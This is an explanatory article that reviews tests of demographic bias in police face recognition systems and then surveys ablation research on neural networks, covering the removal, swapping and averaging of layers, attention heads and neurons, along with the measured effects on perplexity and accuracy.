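The Home Office has bought a new algorithm from Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports a test of it with the same volunteers and kinds of search. The algorithm's scores are on a different scale. True matches scored between 3,981 and 18,922, and the best false match in each search scored between 1,077 and 3,051. Since the two ranges don't overlap, any threshold between 3,052 and 3,981 gave no errors of either kind for any group.

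Outside that range, results differed between groups. At a threshold of 2,010, the false positive identification rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for white women, though only the difference between age groups was statistically significant. At 7,727, the software found the true match for 90.2% of Black women and 95.3% of Black men, a significant difference. The groups' scores still differ, but the algorithm is equitable in this test because the gap between the scores of true and false matches is wide enough to set a threshold within it. Poorer photographs would lower the scores of true matches, and a database of 19 million would raise the highest scores of false matches, so the gap is likely to be narrower in police use and may disappear.

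The Home Office planned operational tests for early 2026. According to Bot Mutiny, the inspectors still found in November 2026 that the algorithm was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. This suggests that the police were still using Cognitec's software at the time. That same month, the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) announced government plans for a statutory framework and a new independent oversight body.

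### Live cameras

Live face recognition compares people who walk past a camera with a watchlist and alerts an officer to a match. Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, tested the NEC software that the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police were using. Volunteers joined the crowds at five real police deployments in London and Cardiff in the summer of 2022 and walked past the cameras about 4,000 times. Mansfield then replayed the video at several thresholds against a watchlist of 178,000 custody photographs.

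| Threshold | Walks with a correct match | People falsely matched | Asian | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 79% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.62 | 82% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 15 | 4 | 11 | 0 |
| 0.56 | 94% | 33 | 8 | 22 | 3 |

Black volunteers made 29% of the walks but were two-thirds of the people falsely matched at a threshold of 0.56, a statistically significant imbalance. At the software's default of 0.60, Mansfield found no significant difference by gender or ethnicity in false or correct matches. The correct match rate was 84% for people under 21 and 93% for the oldest group, partly because most of the youngest volunteers came on the busiest day, when taller people in the crowd could hide them from the camera.

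A finding of "no significant difference" is weak when it rests on so few people. Mansfield's headline figures for 0.60 use looser settings for detecting faces, which raised the rate of correct matches to 89% and the number of people falsely matched to seven. None of the seven was white, and all were aged 21 to 30, a group that made about a quarter of the walks. If age had no effect, all seven would fall into one age group less than once in a thousand tests. So the conclusion that false matches at 0.60 showed no significant imbalance looks doubtful for age, and for ethnicity it may only mean that the test was too small.

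The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (March 2026) tests another live system on the same video. Apollo 4 uses yet another threshold scale, on which raising the threshold by 3.5 roughly halves the false positive identification rate. At 40, the rate was 10.2% for Black women and 0.2% for white women. At 50, it was 2.7% and zero, and the differences by gender and ethnicity were still significant. At 55, which some police deployments have used, there were seven false alerts, too few to show a difference between groups, and the system correctly matched 89% of the walks that should have produced a match. There were no false alerts from 61 upward, but at 63 the share of those walks correctly matched fell to 83%.

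The seven alerts at a threshold of 55 came from three people, an Asian man, a Black man and a Black woman. Each volunteer was asked to walk past about ten times, and the alert rate averaged 0.83% across the 60 Black women, so this one woman set off about five of the seven alerts. Ten walks by one person are much weaker evidence about a group than one walk each by ten people, so the test's 4,000 walks are weaker evidence than 4,000 walks by different people would be.

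The National Physical Laboratory counts the system as equitable at a threshold of 55 because the differences between groups were not significant. At 50, the laboratory's verdict depends on the size of the watchlist. Police guidance suggests a false alert rate below 1 in 1,000. With a watchlist of 18,000, the expected rate for Black women is about 1 in 375, so the system fails. With a watchlist of 1,800, the rate is about 1 in 3,700 and the system passes, although the threshold and the ratio between the groups are the same.

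### Amazon Rekognition and Congress

A 2018 dispute shows how hard it is to attribute a result to the threshold when other things also change. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Rekognition, Amazon's face recognition service, to compare photographs of every member of the US Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs. At a threshold of 80%, Rekognition falsely matched 28 members to people who had been arrested. Nearly 40% of those members were people of colour, who made up about 20% of Congress.

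Amazon replied that a threshold of 80% was far too low for police work and that it recommended 99%. It ran its own search for members of Congress at 99% and got no false matches. But its database held more than 850,000 faces from a collection that academic researchers use, so Amazon had changed the threshold, the number of faces and the kind of photograph at once.

Amazon's larger database can't explain its better result, because more faces give more chances of a false match. The kind of photograph might explain it, since arrest photographs and the pictures in the academic collection may differ in how closely they resemble official portraits. A test that isolates the threshold would have to search the ACLU's database at 99%, or Amazon's at 80%. The higher threshold would very likely have removed most of the 28 matches, but Amazon's test doesn't show how many.

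Neither test measured how many true matches the higher threshold would miss, since both counted only false matches. The ACLU had a good reason to test at 80%, which was Amazon's default setting. A police force that never changed the default would have got results like the ACLU's, whatever Amazon recommended.

### Why the groups' scores differ

We can estimate how far apart two groups' scores are by comparing their error rates at several thresholds. In the Cognitec test, 14.9% of searches for white women gave a false positive at a threshold of 0.70. The rate for Black women falls to that level at about 0.785. Comparing the thresholds at which each group's rate is 3.2% gives a similar distance, so the highest-scoring false matches for Black women score roughly 0.08 higher than those for white women. This difference accounts for the unequal error rates at 0.80, but the comparison doesn't explain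 what causes it.

The laboratory used about equal numbers of Black and white women in the database, so Black women's photographs did not get more false matches simply because there were more Black women to match against. Cognitec may have trained its network on too few Black women for it to learn to tell them apart well, or the cameras may have captured less detail in darker skin. A threshold sweep can't distinguish between these two explanations.

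The Idemia test used the same volunteers and photographs as the Cognitec test. At a threshold where Idemia's overall false positive identification rate was 2.0%, the rate was 2.4% for Black subjects and 1.5% for white subjects. Cognitec's rates were 5.5% and 0.04% when its overall rate was 2.7%. The photographs alone therefore can't explain the size of Cognitec's gap, and much of it must come from how its network processes them. But the two companies' networks may differ in their training data, their layers and all their weights. To find out which part of a network causes the difference in scores, a researcher has to change its parts.

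## Removing or rearranging whole layers

A layer is the largest part that researchers usually remove from a network. Let h_l stand for the numbers that leave layer l (in a transformer, the residual stream) and f_l for the calculation inside the layer. In a *residual network*, each layer adds its result to whatever it received:

h_l = h_(l−1) + f_l(h_(l−1))

A researcher skips the layer by deleting the second term, which leaves h_l = h_(l−1). The next layer then receives the skipped layer's input. If the skipped layer's contribution was small, this is nearly the same as what the next layer would normally receive.

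In networks without these connections, h_l = f_l(h_(l−1)), so each layer overwrites its input instead of adding to it. Removing a layer gives the next one numbers unlike any it received in training. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, trained a 15-layer VGG network, which is of this older kind, and a 110-layer residual network to classify small photographs. They then deleted parts one at a time without retraining. Deleting any layer of the VGG network reduced its accuracy to chance. The residual network's layers formed 54 blocks, each with its own bypass, and deleting a block usually made no noticeable difference, though deleting one that reduces the image's resolution did modest damage.

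To explain this, the researchers wrote the network out in full. With two blocks, the output is

h_2 = h_0 + f_1(h_0) + f_2(h_0 + f_1(h_0))

In a network with two blocks, information can pass through both, only the first, only the second or neither, which makes four paths. A network with n blocks has 2ⁿ paths, and deleting a block removes half of them. Deleting ten blocks from a network of 54 left about one path in a thousand, but the network still classified about 80% of the photographs correctly. Shuffling the blocks also raised the error gradually. Veit and colleagues concluded that the network behaves as if it averages the outputs of its paths, so losing a few of them changes the result little.

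Counting paths makes them look more independent than they are. The last term above splits into one path through f_1 and another around it only if f_2 is linear, meaning that its output for a sum of two inputs is the sum of its outputs for each. The layers of real networks are not linear, so the term doesn't split this way.

### The cost of one missing layer

Researchers usually measure damage to a language model by its *perplexity*, which is lower the better the model predicts a text. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is, on average, as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. When Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, skipped layer 5 of the 24 layers in GPT-2 Medium, the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 19.19 to 20.17. Basu, Basu and Deb (2026), in *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers*, tested 31 of the 32 layers of LLaMA-2-7B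 and found that removing any one of 21 of them raised perplexity by less than 0.5 points.

The second result is the larger change in relative terms. LLaMA-2-7B's perplexity rose by 0.5 points from 5.47, or 9%, while GPT-2 Medium's rose by 0.98 points, or 5%. Percentages make a better comparison, although the models' tests used different texts. The layer numbers start from 0.

| Model | Layer removed | Rise in perplexity |
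|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 5 | 5.1% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 12 | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 9.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 24.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17 | 2.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 6 | 73.9% |

Removing an early layer usually does the most damage. In LLaMA-2-7B, removing layer 0 or layer 1 was catastrophic. A measurement on the smaller GPT-2 Small suggests why. Its layer 0 makes the stream about eleven times larger, so skipping it deprives later layers of most of their usual input. But removing a layer further in can also do serious damage, as with layer 6 of Qwen3-8B. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2026) found that removing only layer 16 from OLMo, a 32-layer model, cut accuracy by an average of 66% across ten datasets.

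Rezaei Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026), in *Is One Layer Enough?*, ran similar tests on six transformers that work on tables. Such a model receives some labelled rows, such as past customers who did or didn't cancel, and predicts the labels of new rows without further training. Across 49 datasets, skipping an early layer usually did the most damage, and skipping a middle or late one did little or none. Skipping early layers did less damage to two of the models, TabICL and LimiX-2M, than to the rest. Both process the table heavily before the first of these layers, which suggests that early layers mainly convert raw input into a form that the rest of the network can use, and matter less when earlier processing has already done this.

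The late layers may be less dispensable than they look. Performance was measured by the area under the ROC curve, which depends only on the order of the scores, so a last layer that corrected every score without changing that order would appear to do nothing.

### Replacing, swapping, repeating and averaging

Removing a layer is only one way to test it. Suppose layer A always adds 2 to its input and the next layer, B, always adds 5.

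| Change | Layers that run | Total added |
|---|---|---|
| None | A, B | 7 |
| Remove A | B | 5 |
| Replace B with A | A, A | 4 |
| Swap A and B | B, A | 7 |
| Repeat A | A, A, B | 9 |

Replacing one layer with another shows whether the second can do the first's job, while swapping two layers shows whether their order matters. Here the order doesn't matter, but one layer can't do the other's job. Repeating a layer shows whether the network benefits from, or at least tolerates, doing the same calculation again. Averaging the weights of two layers shows whether those weights are compatible. Garcia found that averaging can do far more damage than swapping, even for layers that can be swapped with little effect. A likely reason is that two layers can perform similar calculations with their neurons in a different order, in which case averaging blends unrelated neurons.

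To measure the effect of a replacement or swap, Garcia used *KL divergence*, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. If the intact model gives the next token y probability p(y) and the changed model gives it q(y), the divergence is the sum over all tokens of p(y) log(p(y)/q(y)). The two distances between layers i and j are:

- Replacement distance: the average divergence after copying j's weights into i's place, or after copying i's into j's, whichever is larger.
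- Interchange distance: the average divergence after the two layers exchange places.

The interchange distance was never larger than the replacement distance in the models tested. That makes sense, because both layers still run after a swap, while replacement removes one of them.

In GPT-2 Medium, 22 of the 23 pairs of neighbouring layers had a replacement distance below 0.10. The exception was layers 0 and 1, at 2.60. Layers 4 and 5 were the closest pair, at 0.036, but removing layer 5 still raised perplexity by 5.1%, almost as much as the 5.4% from removing layer 15, which was in none of the ten closest pairs. When most layers have a near-substitute, the exact distance seems to matter little.

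In larger models, the choice of test can matter a lot. Garcia used each distance to choose which layers to remove and compared the results with those from removing layers at random. Each cell gives the layers removed and the rise in perplexity.

| Model and number removed | Chosen by interchange | Chosen by replacement | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, one | 17: 2.5% | 32: 11.2% | 10: 6.6% |
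| Qwen3-8B, three | 15, 17, 20: 10.2% | 28, 31, 32: 48.1% | 10, 20, 25: 17.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, one | 25: 9.2% | 11: 9.2% | 3: 20.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, three | 24–26: 40.3% | 9–11: 39.1% | 14, 19, 22: 40.4% |

For Qwen3-8B, choosing layers by replacement distance worked worse than choosing them at random. The three layers chosen by interchange distance came from a version of the method that searched only a promising stretch of the network, but a version that spread its choices out still did much better than replacement, at 15.3%. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two distances selected entirely different layers, yet removing either set did about as much damage as removing three random layers. Garcia links this to how easily the layers substitute for each other. In Llama-3.1-8B, 27 of 31 neighbouring pairs had a replacement distance below 0.05, while in Qwen3-8B no pair was below 0.10.

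It is less clear why interchange distance should predict how much removing a layer harms the model. Two layers that can trade places may still depend heavily on each other, contrary to Garcia's argument. If one layer doubles its input and the next triples it, a 1 becomes a 6 in either order, but the tripling layer adds 2 when it runs alone and 4 when it runs after the doubling layer. Even full independence wouldn't make a layer safe to remove, since layers A and B above are independent and removing either changes the total. Interchange distance worked well in practice on Qwen3-8B, but a researcher would need to check it on each new model.

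Rezaei Balef and colleagues report that swapping layers does more harm in tabular models than in language models. Repeating a layer slightly improved two of the six tabular models they tested, LimiX-16M and the first version of TabPFN. They cite a 2025 finding by Sun and colleagues that repeating a single layer severely damaged performance in language models.

How a model was trained also affects which rearrangements it tolerates. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (Kapl, Angelis and colleagues, 2025) studies language models that gain layers during training. In a method called MIDAS, researchers train a shallow model, copy a block of four layers from its middle, insert the copy next to the original and continue training. They repeat this until the model reaches the intended depth, which was 24 layers for the study's main model.

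Swapping two single layers did little harm to the grown model or to an ordinary one of the same size, except near the input. Swapping larger blocks quickly degraded the ordinary model, but the grown one lost relatively little accuracy with blocks of up to four layers. With eight-layer blocks from the middle, the ordinary model's accuracy fell to chance, while the grown model's stayed above it.

The grown model's blocks began as copies of one another and still had similar weights at the end of training, so swapping blocks puts a similar block in each position. The order of layers within a block remained important. Reversing four consecutive layers harmed the grown model far more than swapping blocks did, especially when the four layers spanned two blocks.

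### Predicting the cost without removing anything

Testing every layer by removal is slow. Hinostroza and colleagues took 4.6 hours on average to choose and remove a quarter of LLaMA-3-8B's layers by measuring accuracy after each removal. With a similarity score, the job took less than nine minutes. The usual score, often called Block Influence, compares the stream x that enters a layer with the stream y that leaves it:

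score = 1 − (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between x and y. The researcher averages the score over the tokens of a sample text and removes the layers that score lowest, on the theory that a layer that barely changes the stream's direction can't be doing much. *GatePrune* (2025) reports that removing four of LLaMA 13B's 40 layers this way lowered average accuracy by 1.7 to 3.9 percentage points, and removing eight lowered it by 9.2 to 11.2.

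The theory fails when a later layer depends on a small change. Suppose the stream consists of two numbers, 100 and 0, and the last layer outputs yes if the second number is positive and no otherwise. A layer that changes the 0 to 1 has a score of about 0.00005, but removing it changes the answer. Another layer could change the 100 to −100, with a score close to 2, without affecting the answer.

Hinostroza and colleagues prove a general version. For any dataset of distinct inputs and any positive score, however small, they can construct a transformer that gets every answer right but gets every answer wrong when its lowest-scoring layer is removed. The proof doesn't show that training usually produces such transformers. They also compared the score with the measured loss of accuracy for the 28 middle layers of three trained models on ten tasks. The correlation was moderate in Pythia (0.46 in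 absolute value), weak in Mistral (0.23) and weaker still in OLMo (0.15), where the crucial layer 16 has a very low score. They report that the score gave a layer the wrong rank 93.8% of the time, but this counts being one place off out of 28 as an error. Their figure for substantial errors, 53.6%, is more informative.

Basu and colleagues propose a different score. They add a small disturbance to the stream at the start of the network and track its size relative to the stream. A layer that neither amplifies nor shrinks the disturbance is a candidate for removal. When they used each score to choose eight layers to delete from LLaMA-2-7B, the two sets had no layers in common.

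| Layers deleted | Chosen by | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5.47 | 72.3% |
| 21, 23–29 | Block Influence | 25.3 | 59.9% |
| 7, 9–14, 30 | Disturbance score | 16.2 | 58.3% |
| 10–14, 24, 26, 30 | Both scores combined | 14.2 | 60.0% |

Deleting the late layers did much more harm to text prediction than deleting the other set, but no more harm to accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The accuracies are based on 1,200 questions, so a difference of 1.6 points could easily be chance. The disturbance score had a correlation of 0.46 with the measured harm from removing single layers in LLaMA-2-7B, but only 0.12 in Mistral-7B. Block Influence had no statistically significant correlation with that harm in either model.

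Block Influence can also fail badly. Garcia used it to choose three layers to remove from Llama-3.1-8B. Removing the chosen layers (2, 3 and 5) raised perplexity by 489.5%, about twelve times the rise from removing three random layers. Basu and colleagues used a version that selected only late layers in LLaMA-2-7B. The contrast may reflect differences in how the researchers computed the score, as well as differences between the models.

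### Duplicates, refinement or stages

A layer can be removed with little effect either because other layers do the same work or because it contributes little. Researchers often call removable layers redundant, which suggests the first explanation. The replacement tests support it for GPT-2 Medium and Llama-3.1-8B, where most neighbouring layers can replace each other. The second explanation better fits Qwen3-8B, where no neighbouring layers are close substitutes but removing layer 17 raises perplexity by only 2.5%.

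Another reading is that the layers refine a single answer in small steps. If so, the network should already have a reasonable answer partway through. Rezaei Balef and colleagues tested this by training a separate output stage for each layer of their tabular models. Predictions were already good after the early layers. They then trained a small model whose single layer runs up to six times. It performed almost as well as a model with six separate layers, while a single layer that ran once did clearly worse.

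The looped model shows that repeated refinement is enough for the task, but the ordinary six-layer model may work differently, since it was trained separately. Swapping a tabular model's layers does considerable damage, so the layers don't all do the same thing.

Refinement in its simplest form also implies that each layer makes much the same contribution whatever the earlier layers did. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, measured how far this is from the truth. For an earlier layer i and a later layer j, they calculate

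f_j(h + f_i(h)) − f_j(h)

which is the change in layer j's contribution caused by layer i. Dividing its size by the size of layer j's full contribution gives a ratio. For the tripling layer that follows a doubling layer, the ratio is (4 − 2)/4, or 0.5. In Pythia-6.9B, the average for neighbouring layers was 0.30 before training and 0.54 after it, and it rose in all seven models they studied. Training therefore makes layers more dependent on each other.

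The dependence also affects the output. When Kim and Lim subtracted this change from Pythia-6.9B's stream, perplexity rose to 6.6 times its normal level, compared with 3.0 times for a random change of the same size. In Amber-7B the figures were 2.3 and 1.2. However, the method runs layer j on a stream that has skipped layer i, which never happens in normal use, so part of the measured dependence may be a reaction to strange input.

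This dependence is uneven, which helps reconcile it with the small effect of removing most layers. In Pythia-410M, it is concentrated in the early layers, just after the first few. Removing layers 5 to 7, the group of three with the strongest dependence, raised perplexity from 34.7 to 2,130. Removing layers 10 to 12, where it was weakest, raised perplexity to 84. Removing layers with weak dependence can still do a lot of damage, because a layer can be vital for what it contributes by itself. In Pythia-1B, the pair with the weakest dependence was layers 1 and 2, and removing them did more damage than removing the pair with the strongest.

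The third reading divides the network into stages. Lad and colleagues (2025) proposed four for language models: early layers assemble tokens into meaningful units, middle layers build up features of the subject, later layers combine candidate predictions, and the last layers sharpen the result. The removal tests fit this account at the start of the network, where skipping a layer does the most harm. The layers of GPT-2 Medium also form three groups by replacement distance (0–2, 3–12 and 13–23), with layers closer to others in their own group than to those outside it. Rezaei Balef and colleagues found similar but less distinct stages in tabular models, with considerable overlap.

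Removal tests can reveal a boundary between groups of layers, but not what each group does. The descriptions of the stages rest mostly on reading the residual stream partway through the model. Gradual refinement within broad stages fits most of the evidence, and duplicate layers seem common in some models and rare in others. Nobody would have expected from this that OLMo depends so heavily on layer 16. When removing a layer does little harm, that may be partly because later layers make up for its absence.

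### Which tasks need which layers

A layer that hardly affects perplexity can still matter for a particular task. Hinostroza and colleagues found that removing layer 14 of OLMo lowered accuracy by about 41% on a set of mathematics problems and about 1% on a set of programming tasks. Removing layer 23 of Mistral raised accuracy by about 25% on the mathematics problems and lowered it by about 6% on the programming tasks.

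The measured effect of removing a layer also depends on how researchers score the answers. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed layers from LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and tested the models on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. When the researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to the listed answers, only the earliest layers mattered much. When the model had to write out its answers to the same questions, removing middle or late layers also caused large drops in performance.

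This complicates their conclusion that retrieval relies on early layers and reasoning on later ones. When LLaMA-3.1-8B had to retrieve the value for a given key, removing one of the first few layers lowered accuracy by as much as 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, while removing any later layer had almost no effect. On GSM8K, a reasoning test made up of school-level word problems, removing layer 6, 23 or 35 of Qwen3-8B caused some of the largest drops, the worst of them more than 0.5. But the researchers scored retrieval by probabilities and GSM8K by written answers, so the scoring method changed along with the task. Reasoning also relied on later layers less consistently than they concluded. In another of their experiments, LLaMA-3.1-8B's accuracy on GSM8K depended most on early and middle layers.

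In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov and colleagues argued that reasoning needs nearly all of a model's layers and factual recall does not. They chose which layers to remove by similarity. Hinostroza and colleagues repeated the test on LLaMA-3-8B but chose layers by their measured effect on accuracy. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage, accuracy stayed above 75% after they removed 22% of the layers. On GSM8K, removing two layers did minimal harm. At least part of the apparent need for nearly every layer therefore came from how Gromov and colleagues chose the layers to remove.

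Some single layers are still critical for reasoning. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed one layer at a time from Qwen, Llama and Mistral models with seven or eight billion weights. Removing certain layers, which differed from model to model, sharply reduced accuracy on GSM8K and programming problems, while news summaries mostly kept their quality.

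Small errors adding up may explain this. A model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time completes a 100-step solution without a mistake 90% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds only 37% of the time. A slight general loss of quality could therefore ruin long solutions even if no layer had a special role in reasoning.

To separate these possibilities, Shrestha and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B 200 short sums, such as (7 + 5) − 6, and checked only the first token of the answer. Removing certain layers near the middle of the network still lowered accuracy substantially. Errors could not have built up over earlier steps, because there were none, so the missing layers must have affected the arithmetic itself. In Qwen, removing layer 23 caused a similarly specific fault, a sharp increase in unbalanced parentheses in code.

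Accumulating errors may still play a part in very long solutions. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models between 512 and 8,192 tokens to think before answering. Qwen3-8B did better with more tokens when it was intact or missing one layer, but extra tokens helped little when two or three layers were missing. s1.1-7B lost much of the benefit after a single removal and often repeated the same line of a proof until it ran out of tokens. On MMLU, Qwen3-8B's accuracy declined only gradually as layers were removed. The paper's introduction also describes a collapse after one removal on AIME24, a mathematics competition, but that test has only 30 problems, so each one changes the score by more than three percentage points.

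Retraining can restore some of what a model loses when layers are removed. Shrestha and colleagues removed several layers from Llama-3.1-8B, and its accuracy on GSM8K fell to 0.9%. Training it on the intact model's solutions raised its accuracy to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% for the intact model.

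## Disabling attention heads, neurons and single weights

Removing a layer disables all its attention heads and neurons together, so researchers can't tell from the damage which of them mattered. They can also switch off a single head, neuron or weight while the model runs and leave the rest of the layer on.

### Switching off one part

The heads in a layer work in parallel, and the layer adds up their outputs. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, multiplied each output by a number ξ before the addition:

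attention output = ξ₁ × (head 1) + ξ₂ × (head 2) + …

With every ξ equal to 1, the model is intact. Setting one of them to 0 removes that head.

Researchers usually remove a neuron by setting its output to zero, though some use its average output instead. Removing a weight deletes one product from one neuron's sum. A weight of 0.5 contributes 1 to the sum if its input is 2, but 100 if its input is 200, so the size of a weight poorly predicts the effect of removing it.

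Information can also lie along a *direction*, a fixed mixture of many neurons' outputs. If h is the list of outputs and d is a direction of length 1, the researcher removes the part of h that points along d:

h′ = h − (h · d)d

Suppose two neurons output 5 and 0, so h is (5, 0), and d is (0.6, 0.8). The product h · d is 3, so the researcher subtracts 3 × (0.6, 0.8) from h and gets h′ = (3.2, −2.4). Both outputs have changed, and h′ · d is zero. Setting the second neuron to zero is the special case in which d is (0, 1), and it would change nothing here because that neuron already outputs 0.

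A full scan removes one part at a time and runs the model on all the test inputs each time. Kadem and Zheng (2026) point out in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that the number of runs needed to scan single heads is the number of layers times the number of heads per layer. BERT, an early language model from Google, has 12 layers of 12 heads, so it needs 144 runs. Scanning single weights this way is impractical, because a model with seven billion weights would take about 220 years at one second per run.

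As a shortcut, Michel and colleagues also calculated how steeply the model's error changes as each ξ moves slightly away from 1, and averaged the absolute values over many inputs. If they had averaged the signed values, inputs on which a head helps would have cancelled out those on which it hurts. One forward and one backward pass per input gives the figure for every head. This figure reflects a tiny change rather than a complete removal, but it worked better than the measured effects of single removals for choosing groups of heads to delete.

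### Most heads in a translation model

Michel and colleagues most closely studied a model that translates English into French. Its encoder, the half that processes the English sentence, has six layers of 16 heads. They removed these 96 heads one at a time and measured translation quality by BLEU, a score for overlap with human translations. The intact model had a BLEU score of 36.05.

Only eight removals changed the score by a statistically significant amount, and four of those raised it. The largest loss was 0.53 points and the largest significant gain was 0.24. The researchers counted a result as significant if chance would produce it less than 1% of the time, so about one of the eight is probably due to chance. Most of BERT's heads were similarly dispensable when the model judged whether one sentence follows from another.

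They then removed every head in a layer except the best one. Most layers still worked about as well. The clear exception was the last layer where the French half of the translation model takes information from the English half. Leaving only one head there lowered the score by 13.56 points.

These results don't show that most heads are useless, because removing a single head only tests whether the model can do without it while it still has all the others. When the researchers removed heads throughout the network, the translation model could lose about 20% of them, and BERT about 40%, before performance dropped noticeably. Removing more heads made performance fall sharply.

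The effects of removing single heads carried over to other text. Michel and colleagues repeated the removals on a second test set for each model, and the effects on the two sets had a correlation above 0.5. Differences in importance between heads seem to develop during training. In a smaller translation model, the heads were about equally important after the first one or two passes through the training data. From the tenth pass on, the researchers could remove up to 40% of the heads and keep 85–90% of the score.

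### Neurons that respond to one kind of thing

Some neurons in image classifiers respond mainly to recognisable things, such as dog heads or bicycle wheels. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) tested whether the network's performance depends on these neurons, which bears on whether they explain how it recognises dogs and bicycles.

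They measured how strongly each unit favours one class of image. (In most image networks, a *unit* is one neuron that the network applies at every location in the picture.) With μ_max for the unit's average activity on its favourite class and μ_rest for its average on all the others, the index is

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

A unit whose average activity is 0.9 on cats and 0.1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.8. Selectivity is 0 when a unit's average activity is the same on every class.

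The researchers then set units to zero one at a time. In a network that reads handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the harm from removing it was only 0.095. In a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less harm. Selective units were no more important than others in a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

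Morcos and colleagues linked the effect of removing units to how well a network classifies new images. They trained some networks on data with shuffled labels, which can only be memorised, and these lost accuracy faster than normal networks as more units were removed. They also trained 200 networks on the same correctly labelled photographs. The five that did best on new images lost less accuracy from the removals than the five that did worst. They concluded that networks that do well on new images depend little on any single unit, and that a network may not need highly selective units to perform well.

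Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, ran similar tests but measured accuracy on each class separately. One of their networks sorted photographs into 365 kinds of place. When they removed a unit that responded to beds, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms.

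This damage barely shows in overall accuracy, which averages over many classes. A 23-point loss in one of 365 equally common classes lowers overall accuracy by 0.06 points. Misclassifying every youth hostel would lower it by at most 0.27 points.

The bed unit was not unusual. For more than half of the units in the same layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on some class by over 10 points. The worst loss was 50 points, yet no single removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point. The largest gains were slight, whereas chance alone would have produced gains as large as the losses. Chance could still account for some of the losses, because each is the worst result among 365 classes. The classes harmed were also related to what the unit responded to. For example, removing a unit that responded to waterfalls did the most harm to accuracy on photographs of waterfalls, fountains and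 hot springs.

Zhou and colleagues confirmed that removing a selective unit reduces overall accuracy less than removing a less selective one, but found that it does more damage to the class it affects most. A unit that responds only to beds has little influence on the many classes without beds, while a unit that responds to straight edges can affect almost all of them. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* likewise found that some units mattered to most classes, some to particular classes and some to none.

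Pooling the layers can also hide a relationship, as in this made-up example.

| Neuron | Layer | Selectivity | Accuracy lost on removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.1 | 4 points |
| B | 1 | 0.2 | 5 points |
| C | 2 | 0.7 | 1 point |
| D | 2 | 0.8 | 2 points |

Within each layer, the more selective neuron matters more, but across all four neurons the selective ones appear to matter less, because the second layer has the more selective neurons and removing any one of them does less harm. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, found the same kind of reversal in networks trained on images of digits, clothing and small photographs. They ranked neurons by selectivity, removed progressively more of them, and averaged the results over 35 to 50 networks of each kind. Selectivity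 was a poor guide to importance across the whole network but a useful one within a layer, at least for neurons that turn negative sums into zero.

The result also depends on what the neurons are selective for. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, cite a 2018 study by Ukita in which removing units tuned to lines at a particular angle did more harm than removing untuned ones. This is unsurprising, because angles are useful for recognising nearly everything.

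Leavitt and Morcos object to the whole method because removing a unit from a trained network can't show whether the network needed to learn selective units. The network learned its other weights with that unit present. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes their alternative, which is to penalise selectivity during training and see how well the resulting network does. That is a good way to find out whether selectivity is useful in general. But explaining why an existing classifier called a picture a bedroom still requires studying that classifier, where the bed unit does matter.

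### Heads that appear in reasoning models

Much of a language model's ability to write out long chains of reasoning comes from post-training, which follows its initial training on text. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, looked for attention heads that post-training brings into use. They mapped the components most involved in answering mathematics problems, once before post-training and once after, and counted a head as a reasoning head if it appeared only in the later map.

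They then set groups of about five to ten heads to zero in two DeepSeek models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights. For comparison, they also removed heads that appeared only in the earlier map and heads involved in trivia questions. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. AMC, like AIME, is a mathematics competition, and GPQA is a set of hard science questions.

| Model | Heads removed | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | AMC |
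|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | 30.0 | 26.6 | 18.6 | 66.2 |
| 1.5B | Reasoning | 26.6 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 59.0 |
| 1.5B | Earlier map only | 30.0 | 23.3 | 12.1 | 53.0 |
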